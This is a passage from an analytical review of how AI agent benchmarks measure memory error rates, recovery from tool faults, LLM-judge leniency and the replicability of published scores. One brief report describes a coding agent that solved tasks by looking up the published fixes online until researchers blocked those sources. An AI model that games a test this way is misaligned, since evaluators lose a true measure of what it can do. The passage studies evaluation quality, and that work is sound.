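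Someone who tested HippoRAG only with Qwen and the original prompt would have concluded that its memory was very poor. Using one prompt for every system removes this problem, but it can disadvantage a system whose entries need explaining. A buyer who wants the whole product would reasonably test each system with its own prompt.

### A ten-point difference after a re-evaluation

*Memory-R2* reports 80.99% accuracy on LoCoMo, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. When Xia and colleagues evaluated the released model, they got 71.26%. The error rate rose by about half, from 19.0% to 28.7%, without any further training. Accuracy for the version that uses GPT-OSS-120B to write its answers fell by a similar amount, from 87.10% to 77.87%.

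Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's prompt. They based theirs on Mem0's evaluation, while the original study used its own. This is plausible, because a stricter judge would lower both versions' scores, and a difference of nearly 10 points is too large to be chance variation between runs. But both studies used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and instructed it to be generous and accept an answer that touches on the same topic as the reference. Xia and colleagues also generated new answers instead of regrading the old ones, so something else in the set-up may have changed. Grading one saved set of answers with both prompts would take little work and would show whether the prompt explains the difference.

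Whatever the cause, scores from the two studies shouldn't be ranked together. In the original study, Memory-R2 was about 9 points ahead of another system, MemAgent, which scored 71.52%. Xia and colleagues list Memory-R2 with its new score and MemAgent with its old one, which puts MemAgent slightly ahead. They warn that the older results are for reference only, but a reader who skips the notes would rank the two systems in the wrong order.

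### Errors in the answer key

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) identifies 99 wrong reference answers among 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One of these answers is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption calls it a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search term that the annotators used to find the photo. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the reference answer gives Sunday's date. A further 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong person.

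The Ferrari also appears in the instructions that Xia and colleagues give their memory manager, as an example of a detail to record word for word. An answer from the benchmark seems to have leaked into a system tested on it. One question can hardly change the score, but nobody would notice this kind of leak from the results.

Because of faults in LoCoMo's answer key, a perfect system would score about 93.6% if the judge applied the key strictly. This matters most for the best systems. Uni-Mem's error rate on LoCoMo is 11.2%, and the faults could account for more than half of that if they are spread evenly over the conversations.

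Penfield Labs also tested the judge by writing a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions and having GPT-4o-mini grade them with the prompts used in published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.8% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of the vague answers that named the right topic without any of the details.

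Penfield Labs doesn't say in the post whether it sells a memory product. If it sells one, it would benefit from casting doubt on competitors' scores. But it has published its scripts and the list of errors it found, so anyone can check the audit.

Other researchers compared LLM judges with people on the ordinary answers that systems produce and found 91% to 98% agreement. For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues reported agreement above 97%. These results are compatible with the audit because most ordinary answers are either right or wrong in some specific way, and judges handle both well.

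A judge's high agreement with human grading can hide an advantage for systems that retrieve the right conversation but answer vaguely. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, so its true error rate is 20%, and the judge accepts every correct answer. If one in ten of the wrong answers is vague, the audit's figures imply that the judge accepts about 16% of the wrong answers. The judge then agrees with a person on 97% of all answers, and the reported error rate is 17%. If all of the wrong answers are vague, agreement is still 87%, but the reported error rate falls to 7%.

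The judge accepted 63% of the answers written to fool it. Penfield Labs concludes that score differences smaller than 63 points mean nothing, which goes too far because this acceptance rate isn't a margin of error. Mistakes in the answer key also affect every system that answers the same questions, so they partly cancel when people compare systems.

### What stays the same when the judge changes

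Ma and colleagues ran the test that is missing for Memory-R2. They kept the conversations, the stored memories and the reconstructed facts from their audit, and changed only the judge. The original judge was GPT-5.4-mini, and they tried four others, including two Claude models. These are the scores for reconstructions from five retrieved entries:

| Memory system | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
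|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.473 | 0.486 |
| Every turn stored unchanged | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Mem0 | 0.473 | 0.475 | 0.410 | 0.419 |
| Mem-T | 0.465 | 0.471 | 0.414 | 0.420 |

Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge lowered every score by about 0.05 to 0.07. A-Mem dropped from just above 0.5 to just below, which would matter if 0.5 were the minimum acceptable score. Only Mem0 and Mem-T, which were originally 0.008 apart, swapped places. Across all the judges, the order stayed the same in all 22 comparisons between systems that originally differed by at least 0.03, and in all 69 such comparisons between kinds of fact. Rewording the scoring prompt had a similarly small effect.

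Changing the stage affected the ranking more than changing the judge did. The system that simply keeps every turn scores highest with access to the whole store, at 0.624, but A-Mem scores highest with five entries. Mem-T scores only 0.130 on the whole store because it writes so much that its store usually doesn't fit in the context window of the model doing the reconstruction.

The error rate depends even more on the kind of fact tested. With five entries, Mem0 scored 0.736 on preferences about how the assistant should help and 0.242 on past events in the user's life. The same system would have a much higher error rate on a benchmark with more questions about events.

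This stability may not extend to every benchmark. Ma and colleagues' judges grade on a five-level scale, which allows for partly right answers, while LoCoMo's judge must choose between correct and wrong and is told to be generous. If one system gives vaguer answers than another, a lenient judge could change their ranking even when the gap between them is large.

### Does memory improve later work?

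A memory system can answer questions about the past without helping an agent perform tasks better, and a poorly designed test can easily miss this. In Ma and colleagues' audit, agents completed 99.9% of the users' tasks, but so did an agent with no memory. Testing whether memory is useful requires tasks on which it can make a difference.

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from programming tasks. It pairs tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with earlier tasks from the same repositories and labels how relevant each earlier task is to the final one. The agent works through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system takes notes, then attempts the final task with those notes. The experiments ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code on the Verified tasks.

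The study had to block sources that could reveal the solutions, because with open web access the agent solved 93.3% of the 344 tasks without any memory, often by finding the published fix. Blocking those sources lowered the rate to 73.2%. The study then focused on 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three runs.

In new runs, the agent solved 35.3% of these tasks without memory and 40.4% with A-Mem and a history of related tasks. The 5.1-point gain is the 11.4% of tasks that went better with memory (the rescue rate) minus the 6.3% that went worse (the harm rate). Adding unrelated tasks to the history cut the gain to 2.8 points, which is within ordinary variation between runs.

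Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from agents that reuse a remembered solution without checking whether it still applies. Some of the harm may not come from memory, though, because an agent that solves a task in some runs and fails it in others would show both rescue and harm even if memory had no effect. The net gain is therefore the safer measure of memory's effect.

Question-answering benchmarks don't measure this harm. An agent can recall an old bug fix perfectly and still do worse work by applying it to the wrong bug. These benchmarks also don't measure everything that makes a history useful. When the agent got the full records of its earlier work instead of notes, it needed between 113 and 142 steps per task, compared with 185 without memory. A-Mem's notes saved hardly any steps. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that notes tend to leave out how the agent did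 the work, and that this information lets it skip steps the next time. However, the full records required 16 to 33 million input tokens per task, compared with 6 to 7 million for A-Mem.

Some evidence links better recall to better behaviour. Ma and colleagues gave a model the five entries that each system retrieved and had it answer questions in character as the user. The three memory systems scored between 4.10 and 4.13 out of 5, against 3.88 without memory, and ranked in the same order as in the audit. Memory clearly helped, but the differences between the systems are too small to establish a ranking.

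*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems on ten benchmarks, with the same agent using memory in the same way. Five of the benchmarks measure performance. They include LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but also Evo-Memory, which tests whether an agent improves at tasks with experience. No system came first on all five, so a low error rate on questions about old conversations is not enough to identify the best system for other uses.

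The other five cover privacy, users' control over their data, and security, where an error means something different. If a user asks the system to delete a medical detail and it later recalls that detail correctly, the recall would count as a success under LoCoMo's scoring but as a failure in a deletion test. The same applies when the system reveals a true fact to the wrong person. Goel and colleagues found that systems with strong performance scores can do poorly on these tests, and that limiting what a system may recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but also made the agent less helpful. They report the results side by side instead of combining them, partly because a memory system that stores nothing would never disclose anything.

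## What counts as recovery in a recovery rate?

A recovery rate is meant to measure an agent's ability to notice and work around the problems that usually arise in long tasks, such as a tool timing out or the agent typing into the wrong field. As with memory errors, the result depends on what researchers count as recovery, and papers from 2026 use at least four definitions.

### Four definitions

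Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied errors that agents made on their own while using websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors in 1,259 recorded runs, and three researchers checked the marks. The recovery rate is

ρ = R / (R + N),

where R is the number of errors the agent resolved before the run ended and N is the number it didn't. In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. This counts as a recovered error whether or not the agent went on to finish the task. In total, agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%.

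Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, instead plant faults in simulated tools. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, uses

PRR = (runs that met the fault and responded validly) / (runs that met the fault).

An agent responds validly if it repeats the call after a temporary fault, takes another route after a permanent one, or stops when the task has become impossible. The formula doesn't include the task's final outcome.

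Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, look at what an agent does right after an error message. Their "recovery quality" is

(retries with changed arguments + switches to another tool) / errors.

This formula doesn't test whether the change worked. A keyword search of the tools' output identifies the errors, so it misses wrong results that look normal.

*Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) defines recovery rate in the simplest way, as the share of all runs under faulty conditions that succeed. A successful run counts as a recovery even if no failure occurred during it.

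The same action can be scored differently under these definitions. If a tool times out once, repeating the call unchanged is a valid response in ToolMaze but lowers an agent's recovery quality in LiveClawBench. Stopping when no other route exists also counts for the agent in ToolMaze and against it in LiveClawBench.

### One set of runs, several rates

Suppose researchers plant a fault in each of 100 runs, and 80 of the runs reach it. The agent handles the fault in 60 of those 80 runs and finishes the task in 45 of the 80.

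| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faults handled, among runs that met one | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Tasks finished, among runs that met a fault | 45 / 80 | 56% |
| Tasks finished, among all runs with a planted fault | 45 / 100 | 45% |

The 75% rate follows ToolMaze's definition, and also Duan and colleagues' formula if each run has only one error. The 45% rate follows Vuddanti and Chittiprolu's definition and assumes that the 20 runs that never reached the fault all failed. If 15 of them had succeeded, this rate would be 60%, even though the agent would have handled faults no better.

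Now suppose the harness silently fixed 30 of the 60 handled faults, for instance by repeating a failed request before the model saw an error. The model then saw only 50 faults and handled 30 of them, or 60%. The 75% is the right figure for someone deploying the whole system, but it overstates what the model did. Scores on the original ComtradeBench also overstated this. Duan and colleagues count an agent's built-in retries as self-recovery, so their rates also describe whole systems.

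If the model changed its next call after 45 of the 50 faults it encountered, its recovery quality, as LiveClawBench defines it, would be 90%, even though at least a third of those changes didn't help. Across the 17 models Long and colleagues tested, the correlation between recovery quality and overall score was only 0.36, which isn't statistically significant for so few models.

A success rate under faults also mixes recovery with general ability. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 77.0% of the tasks without faults and 49.0% when a tool failed once with a visible error. Qwen3.5-397B finished 42.0% and 42.3%. Claude therefore had the higher success rate under faults even though the faults reduced its performance far more. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu's figures have the same ambiguity. Their unassisted 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 38.2% of runs, compared with 94.7% for their best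 recovery method. The method clearly helped, but the 38.2% doesn't show how many of the failures were related to faults.

Resolving errors is only loosely related to finishing the task. In the 727 runs where Duan and colleagues found errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they had resolved every error, 18.0% when they had resolved some, and 20.6% when they had resolved none. Some of the marked errors didn't matter much, since a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded. The 40% of runs that failed despite complete recovery may have had a problem that nobody had marked.

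### The choice of faults

ToolMaze sorts tool faults by whether the agent can see them and whether they last. The table shows the average recovery rate of nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| Fault | What the tool does | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and temporary | Returns an error on the first call only | 81.4% |
| Visible and permanent | Always returns an error | 38.1% |
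| Silent and temporary | Returns plausible but wrong data on the first call only | 27.7% |
| Silent and permanent | Always returns plausible but wrong data | 17.6% |

The average over all four is 41%, but the same models would score 81% on a benchmark with only visible, temporary faults. Both figures are correct, but a company whose tool failures are mostly temporary timeouts should expect a rate closer to 81%, while a company with unreliable data should expect a much lower one.

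Recovery rates also depend on whether the prompt warns the agent about failures. With a silent, temporary fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 6.8% of the tasks under the standard prompt and 43.3% under a prompt that mentioned possible failures and outlined ways to recover. Two papers could therefore report very different rates for identical faults if only one used a prompt with those instructions.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion. Across the six open-weight models they base this on, a tenfold increase in size went with 17.9 more points of task success but only 4.9 more points of recovery. That ratio probably also depends on the mix of faults. Half of the faults in the average are silent, and most models do badly on those whatever their size, which leaves little room for a trend.

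### Natural and injected faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing a tool or environment to fail to see how the agent responds. It makes comparisons easier because researchers know what went wrong and when. In ToolMaze, every model that encounters a given fault receives the same faulty reply. Researchers can also test rare but serious faults without waiting for them to happen.

The drawback is that someone has to invent the faults, and ToolMaze's all come from tools. Agents also misread the request, make unsupported assumptions or repeat the same steps when every tool is working. An agent that copes well with a broken weather service may be poor at noticing that it has misunderstood the request.

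Natural errors are the ones agents actually make, but people have to find them and decide where each begins and ends. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts to fix something as part of one error, and a relapse after a successful fix as a new error. Counting each failed attempt separately would have lowered the recovery rate. An agent also has fewer steps left to resolve an error that occurs near the end of a run, so a tighter step limit lowers the rate. The median recovery on the desktop and browser tasks took two steps, but the longest took 78.

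Conditions may also change during a study. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested their method on live weather, travel and finance services, which had real delays and undocumented changes. They did only 50 to 100 runs per service, and report just that more efficient agents still lost less after failures.

### When an agent makes fewer errors

The natural errors that researchers can study are the ones an agent failed to avoid, and those differ from agent to agent. Duan and colleagues' data for the three models that ran on the same set of desktop and browser tasks show why this matters:

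| Model | Runs | Errors | Errors resolved | Recovery rate | Unresolved errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 31 |

Kimi K2.5 resolved a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it left fewer unresolved because it made fewer errors overall. Someone choosing between them by recovery rate alone would prefer Sonnet.

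A careful agent may have a lower recovery rate than a careless one without being any worse at recovering. Suppose both agents resolve 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. On the same tasks, the careless agent makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and resolves 72 + 6 = 78 of the 100, or 78%. The careful agent also makes 20 hard errors but only 20 easy ones, and resolves 18 + 6 = 24 of the 40, or 60%. Its recovery rate is 18 points lower, but it leaves 16 errors unresolved instead of 22.

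Differences in how hard the errors were to fix could explain part of the gap between Kimi and Sonnet, but the data are inconclusive. On tasks where all three models made errors, Kimi resolved 52.7% and Sonnet 64.4%, so a different mix of tasks doesn't explain the gap. The two models may still have made different errors on the same task, and the published rates don't adjust for how hard each error was to fix. Making fewer errors doesn't always go with a lower recovery rate either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made by far the most errors and recovered least often.

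The same kind of selection affects a second finding. After an agent had resolved one error, it resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time. But the agents may already have been able to fix that type of error, which could explain both the first recovery and the later ones.

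Planting the faults reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent still has to reach them. If a weak agent reaches the faulty tool only on easy tasks and a strong agent also reaches it on hard ones, the strong agent's recovery rate is calculated over a harder set of runs. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two agents only on tasks where both reached the fault.

### Knowing which action wins

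Some researchers compare recovery actions rather than agents. They save the state of a failed run, restart from it with different actions, such as retrying or handing the task to a new agent, and record which action does best. They then repeat the comparison to see whether the same action does best again. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that high agreement between these comparisons can't show whether recovery works, even though it can seem to make the result trustworthy.

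Take two equally costly actions that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and try each once. There are three possible results:

- The first action wins alone with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
- The second wins alone with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
- They tie with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Now suppose the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The first action wins alone with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, the second with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and they tie with 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. A record of winners looks the same in both cases, although recovery nearly always works in one and rarely in the other.

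More trials don't help distinguish the two cases. If someone swaps the two actions' results and then turns every success into a failure and every failure into a success, the first action's lead over the second stays the same after every trial, and so does the sequence of winners. In general, if trials are independent, any given record of winners is as likely under success probabilities (p₁, p₂) as under (1 − p₂, 1 − p₁). The average success rate does distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.85 in the first and 0.15 in the second.

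Xu and colleagues then looked for this effect in real agents, using 12 failed runs from RecoveryBench, which restarts agents from failed attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. They gave three GPT-5.6 models eight attempts with each of three actions: retry, verify, or replace the agent. The first four attempts determined the best action, and the last four tested it. With one attempt per action in each comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna's two sets of winners agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Every agreement occurred when all the actions had failed both times. Choosing by agreement gave a success rate of 1.3%, compared with 6.5% for choosing by average result.

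The very low success rates aren't good estimates of how well these models recover. In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model didn't follow the experiment's protocol, and most attempts never reached the tests. These attempts still counted as failures, which increased the agreement.

A second experiment used planning tasks on which the models usually succeeded. For GPT-5.6 Terra in one group of 24 tasks, agreement fell from 40.4% to 8.3% when attempts per action rose from one to four, because the extra attempts broke the ties. Success barely changed, from 76.5% to 76.2%. Agreement can rise or fall as success rises. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success of the three models both on these tasks with one attempt per action and on RecoveryBench, but its agreement was the highest on these tasks and the lowest on RecoveryBench.

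This criticism applies only to reports of which action won, not to reports of how often each action succeeded. But small studies also have trouble detecting differences in success rates. With 512 attempts per action, Xu and colleagues could almost never confirm a 6-percentage-point difference using a cautious statistical bound. An ordinary test needs fewer attempts, but for success rates near 50% it still needs about 1,100 per action for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

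### Did the agent rely on the fault?

A planted fault tests recovery only if it could have misled the agent, and a misled agent hasn't necessarily ignored a warning. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examine how far a fault-injection test can separate these cases. They planted four faults in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks: a return date that is too early, a wrong payment type, a wrong option for an ordered item, and a booking change that the tool reports as successful but never makes. They used 30 cases of each fault and five models, with 1,191 faulted runs in total. In every case, the agent could find contradicting evidence before it first needed the false information. A model attempted a case only if it had already solved the version without a fault.

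A plain count does not distinguish agents that disregard evidence of a fault from agents that fail to check for it. One example is the failed booking change, which an agent can discover by rereading the reservation. In the main set of 141 runs, 101 agents relied on the false confirmation, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. Of these, 17 had already seen the evidence and disregarded it. Another 57 never reread the reservation, and 27 saw the evidence only after they had relied on the confirmation. A harness could fix these 84 failures to check by rereading the reservation automatically.

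Whether agents checked the false confirmation depended heavily on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number that relied on the confirmation rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 had dropped the false claim by the end, compared with 3 of the 17 that had seen it in time. The 17 had already ignored the evidence once, so this doesn't show that late evidence works better. Dropping a false claim doesn't undo anything the agent did because of it. A recovery rate based on the agent's final position would still count the 26 as recoveries, while a rate based on avoiding the mistake would count them as failures.

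Researchers with thousands of runs need software to decide whether each agent relied on the fault. He et al. tested several methods against human labels for 120 faulted runs, plus 40 runs without faults. The agent had relied on the false information in 88 of the faulted runs and not in the other 32. In the table, AgentRx is a tool for diagnosing failed runs, and the last row is a simple baseline calculated from the same counts. Some denominators are smaller than 32 or 40 because some methods didn't produce a result for every run.

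| Method | F₁ for detecting reliance | Wrongly flagged: faulted runs without reliance | Wrongly flagged: runs without a fault | First reliance located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with the record of the run | 0.64 | 15 of 22 | 3 of 39 | 34% |
| LLM judge that also gets a description of the fault | 0.82 | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 | 49% |
| AgentRx, adapted to the task | 0.82 | 16 of 30 | 8 of 39 | 51% |
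| Rules derived from fault-free databases | 0.77 | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Always answering "relied" | 0.85 | 32 of 32 | 40 of 40 | – |

Answering "relied" every time would score higher than an F₁ of 0.82, because agents relied on the fault in most of these runs. The methods mostly detect that a fault is present. They rarely flag a run without a fault, but they often flag an agent that met one and didn't rely on it, even though a recovery rate should credit that agent.

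Errors in detecting reliance severely distort a measured rate. The LLM judge with a description of the fault flagged 80% of the runs without reliance and about 87% of those with it, excluding runs where it gave no verdict. At the same error rates, it would report reliance in 80% of a new set of runs if no agent had relied on the fault, and in about 87% if every agent had. Adapted AgentRx has a wider range, from 53% to 82%, but it would still report reliance in about half the runs of an agent that never relied on the fault. The sample of runs without reliance is small, so these percentages are rough.

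### Which rates to report together

For injected faults, the counts from the invented example are a good minimum to report: how many runs had a planted fault, how many encountered it, how many faults the harness fixed before the model saw them, how many the agent handled, and how many runs finished the task. Readers can calculate any of the rates from these. They also need the success rate on the same tasks without faults, and separate results for each kind of fault.

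For natural errors, the recovery rate should come with the number of errors per run and the number left unresolved. Otherwise an agent can improve its rate by making more mistakes that are easy to fix.

He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether the agent avoided the first mistake and whether it later changed its decision. They treat undoing the damage as a third claim that needs evidence from the environment, such as the final state of the reservation. For studies that compare recovery actions, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement alongside the share of comparisons in which every action failed, the success rate of the chosen action on new attempts, and the average success rate of all actions. They also advise recording which failed state each result came from. When they shuffled those links in an archive of 48 cases, four to six conclusions typically changed, even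 though each action's overall results stayed the same.

Recovery rates should be reported with cost, because extra retries can raise them just as extra attempts can raise other scores. But average cost also depends on which runs are included. ToolMaze gives a run a cost of 0 if the agent recovers without wasted calls and 1 if it fails. It then averages over all runs, counting those that never met the fault as 0. If the 45 successful runs in the invented example wasted no calls, the average cost would be 35/100, or 0.35. Among the 80 runs that met a fault, it would be 0.44. An agent that breaks down before it reaches the faulty tool therefore improves its average.

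## Why are agent results so rarely replicated independently?

Anyone who doubts a published recovery rate or memory error rate can test the same claim with a new implementation, new tasks or another harness, but few people seem to do so. Nobody appears to have counted replications of agent metrics, so the evidence that they are rare is indirect.

One reason is that there is often no earlier result to replicate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) looked for earlier results for nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort. HAL is the official leaderboard for two of its nine benchmarks. On the other seven, it found earlier agent results for 34 of the 84 combinations of model setting and benchmark, and none for the remaining 50. Only two benchmarks had results from the same harness for four or more of the models. These counts cover first results,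 so they don't measure how often results were replicated.

Angermeir and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 18 studies centred on language models. They couldn't get some of them to run, and they fully reproduced none of the rest. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger test by Raff, which reproduced 162 of 255 older machine-learning papers (64%) without the original code. The samples differ too much to show a decline, and neither study gives a rate for agent benchmarks.

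### Four scores for one memory system

The best-documented dispute over an agent metric is between Zep and Mem0, two companies that sell memory systems. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Mem0's own team, tested both products on the LoCoMo benchmark. Zep scored 65.99%, Mem0 scored 66.88%, and a version of Mem0 with a graph of linked facts scored 68.44%. According to the software company Atlan, Zep claimed 84% for its product, Mem0 corrected this to 58.44%, and Zep countered with 75.14%.

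The two sides first disagreed about which questions to count. Memory papers usually leave out LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, which a system should decline to answer, and score only the other 1,540. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) quotes Mem0's co-founder, who insisted on dividing the correct answers in the four ordinary categories by the number of questions in those categories.

That formula suggests that Zep may have reached 84% by counting correct answers to the adversarial questions while leaving those questions out of the total. A score of 58.44% on 1,540 questions means 900 correct answers, so another 394 from the adversarial questions would be enough to reach 84%. This is 88% of the adversarial questions, a plausible share, since Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page about a competing memory system, gives 88.3% for its own product. If Zep had also added the adversarial questions to the total,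 the score could have been at most 1,346 out of 1,986, or 68%. The explanation assumes that both scores came from the same answers. Zep acknowledges an error in its calculation but doesn't describe it.

Zep's corrected score also leaves out the adversarial questions, so the other differences must have another cause. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the 65.99% and the 75.14% both have margins of less than 0.2 points.

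Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* blames the way Mem0 configured Zep's product. Mem0 gave both speakers in each conversation the role of user, so Zep may have treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Mem0 also put dates in the message text instead of in Zep's date field. The third complaint is that Mem0 ran searches one after another, which affects speed rather than accuracy. Timing may also matter, since Chhikara and colleagues noticed that Zep often failed to return what they needed just after they had loaded a conversation, while the same searches worked considerably better several hours later.

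Even a correctly configured system can produce a range of scores. A comparison page by Mem0 lists Zep's own published results, which range from 62% to 83% depending on the retrieval setting.

A third company, Memori Labs, has published LoCoMo scores for several of the same systems. The table shows its scores beside those in Mem0's paper. LangMem is an open-source memory tool.

| System | Overall, Chhikara and colleagues | Overall, Memori Labs | Questions about time, Chhikara and colleagues | Questions about time, Memori Labs |
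|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no memory system | 72.90 | 87.52 | – | 92.70 |
| Zep | 65.99 | 79.09 | 49.31 | 83.33 |
| LangMem | 58.10 | 78.05 | 23.43 | 86.92 |
| Mem0 | 66.88 | 62.47 | 55.51 | 66.47 |

The first row uses no memory system, so its rise of nearly 15 points can't be due to fixing a badly set up one. The rise must come from something else, such as the model that wrote the answers, its prompt or the judge. LangMem's rise of 63 points on questions about time is far larger, which suggests that the dates didn't reach the answering model properly in the earlier test. Zep's rise of 34 points on the same questions supports its complaint about dates. However, Memori Labs isn't neutral, as its own product came first in its table, with 81.95%.

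### Failed reruns and borrowed numbers

Mem0's users have also had trouble repeating its scores. Tanguturi, who promotes a rival benchmark, lists three reports on Mem0's public code page, one from May 2025 and two from January 2026. According to Hebb Mind, the user in the May report got much lower scores than those in the paper. One of the January users scored about 20% because Mem0's platform had stamped the memories with the current date instead of the dates in the conversations. Zep had also accused Mem0 of mishandling dates, so this detail seems easy to get wrong.

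Mem0 says in its documentation that its current scores come from its paid platform, which includes improvements missing from the open-source version, so users of the open-source version shouldn't expect identical numbers. This could explain a failed rerun on someone's own computer, but not the 20%, because that user had run the paid platform.

Two of these reports predate the April 2026 version of Mem0, which scored 91.6%, so they count only against its earlier scores. Hebb Mind nevertheless cites them as evidence that the 91.6% score doesn't reproduce.

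Some results that look like replications seem to be copies. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) cites third-party tests by the company ByteRover, which put Zep at 75.1% and Mem0 at 66.9%. These scores match, to one decimal place, those that Zep and Mem0 published for themselves in 2025, so ByteRover probably took them from there. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* compares 94.7% for Zep with 91.6% for Mem0 and states that both used the same prompts and judge. However, the accuracy and the average of 6,956 tokens per retrieval that it gives for Mem0 are identical to Mem0's own published figures.

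### Settings that nobody published

A replicator has to know how the original team set up every system in the comparison, including competitors' systems. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) describes a case where this information was missing. Letta's researchers had created MemGPT, one of the systems in Mem0's paper, but couldn't work out how Mem0 had loaded the LoCoMo benchmark into it without substantially changing the code. They asked Mem0 and got no answer.

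Chhikara and colleagues, who developed Mem0, may never have run MemGPT. They list it among methods that others had already benchmarked, and they report word-overlap scores for it but no judge score. For A-Mem, another system in that group, they report both the earlier scores and their own rerun. The rerun's F₁ scores, which measure word overlap here, were 23% to 25% lower in each of the four categories. A drop this uniform looks more like the result of different settings than of chance.

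Even a category name can mislead. Zep's overall score in Mem0's paper follows from its category scores only with these numbers of questions:

(282 × 61.70 + 96 × 41.35 + 841 × 76.60 + 321 × 49.31) / 1,540 = 65.99.

The paper calls these categories single-hop, multi-hop, open-domain and temporal, in that order. Hebb Mind uses "single-hop" for the group of 841 questions, "multi-hop" for the 282 and "open-domain" for the 96. Mem0's scores from April 2026 also fit Hebb Mind's labels. Comparing Mem0's "open-domain" score of 72.93% from 2025 with its 76.0% from 2026 would therefore compare results on 841 questions with results on 96 different ones.

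A written description would probably not have prevented these problems, because the teams didn't realise which details mattered. It would be better to release the code and settings that produced each number, and to let the developers of every competing system check their part before publication. Zep's developers, for example, would have noticed the misplaced dates immediately.

### Models and services that change

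Published settings are not enough to replicate a result if the model changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name and address. Services that pass requests on to several providers may also supply versions stored at different numerical precision. Requests can also stop working, as when OpenAI removed one option for its o3 and o4-mini models and broke several harnesses.

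Memory products such as Zep and Mem0 have the same problem, because they run on their owners' servers and improve over time. Anyone who tests Zep today is testing a different version from the one that scored 65.99%. Once a company withdraws an old version, nobody outside the company can replicate its results.

Open weights solve this for the model if the replicator also records the exact files and the software that ran them. For closed models, researchers can save the complete outputs so that others can regrade them with a new judge years later, although they can't produce new outputs.

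### Cost and chance

Large comparisons are expensive, but money alone doesn't explain why so few people replicate single results. HAL's 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, and the about 318,000 attempts in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cost more than $300,000. That is roughly $1 to $2 per attempt. At that rate, five runs of one system on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 would cost between $400 and $900, although long tasks and expensive models can cost far more.

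Labour may be the larger obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues report that before HAL existed, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one at a time could take several more weeks.

Using fewer tasks lowers the cost of a replication but limits which claims it can test. Shi and colleagues found that three well-chosen tasks per benchmark ranked systems in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Three tasks would be too few, however, to check whether a new harness adds 5 points.

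Chance also makes replications hard to interpret. The imagined agent from the first section has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points between runs on 89 tasks. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of 2.8 × √2, or about 4.0 points, and 95% of such differences fall within about 8 points either way. A single rerun that scores 7 points lower is thus too little evidence to tell whether the original result replicates. If the published score was the best of several runs, a single rerun will also tend to score lower. Replicators can address these problems by using enough runs and deciding beforehand how large a difference would count against the original claim.

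### Code without records

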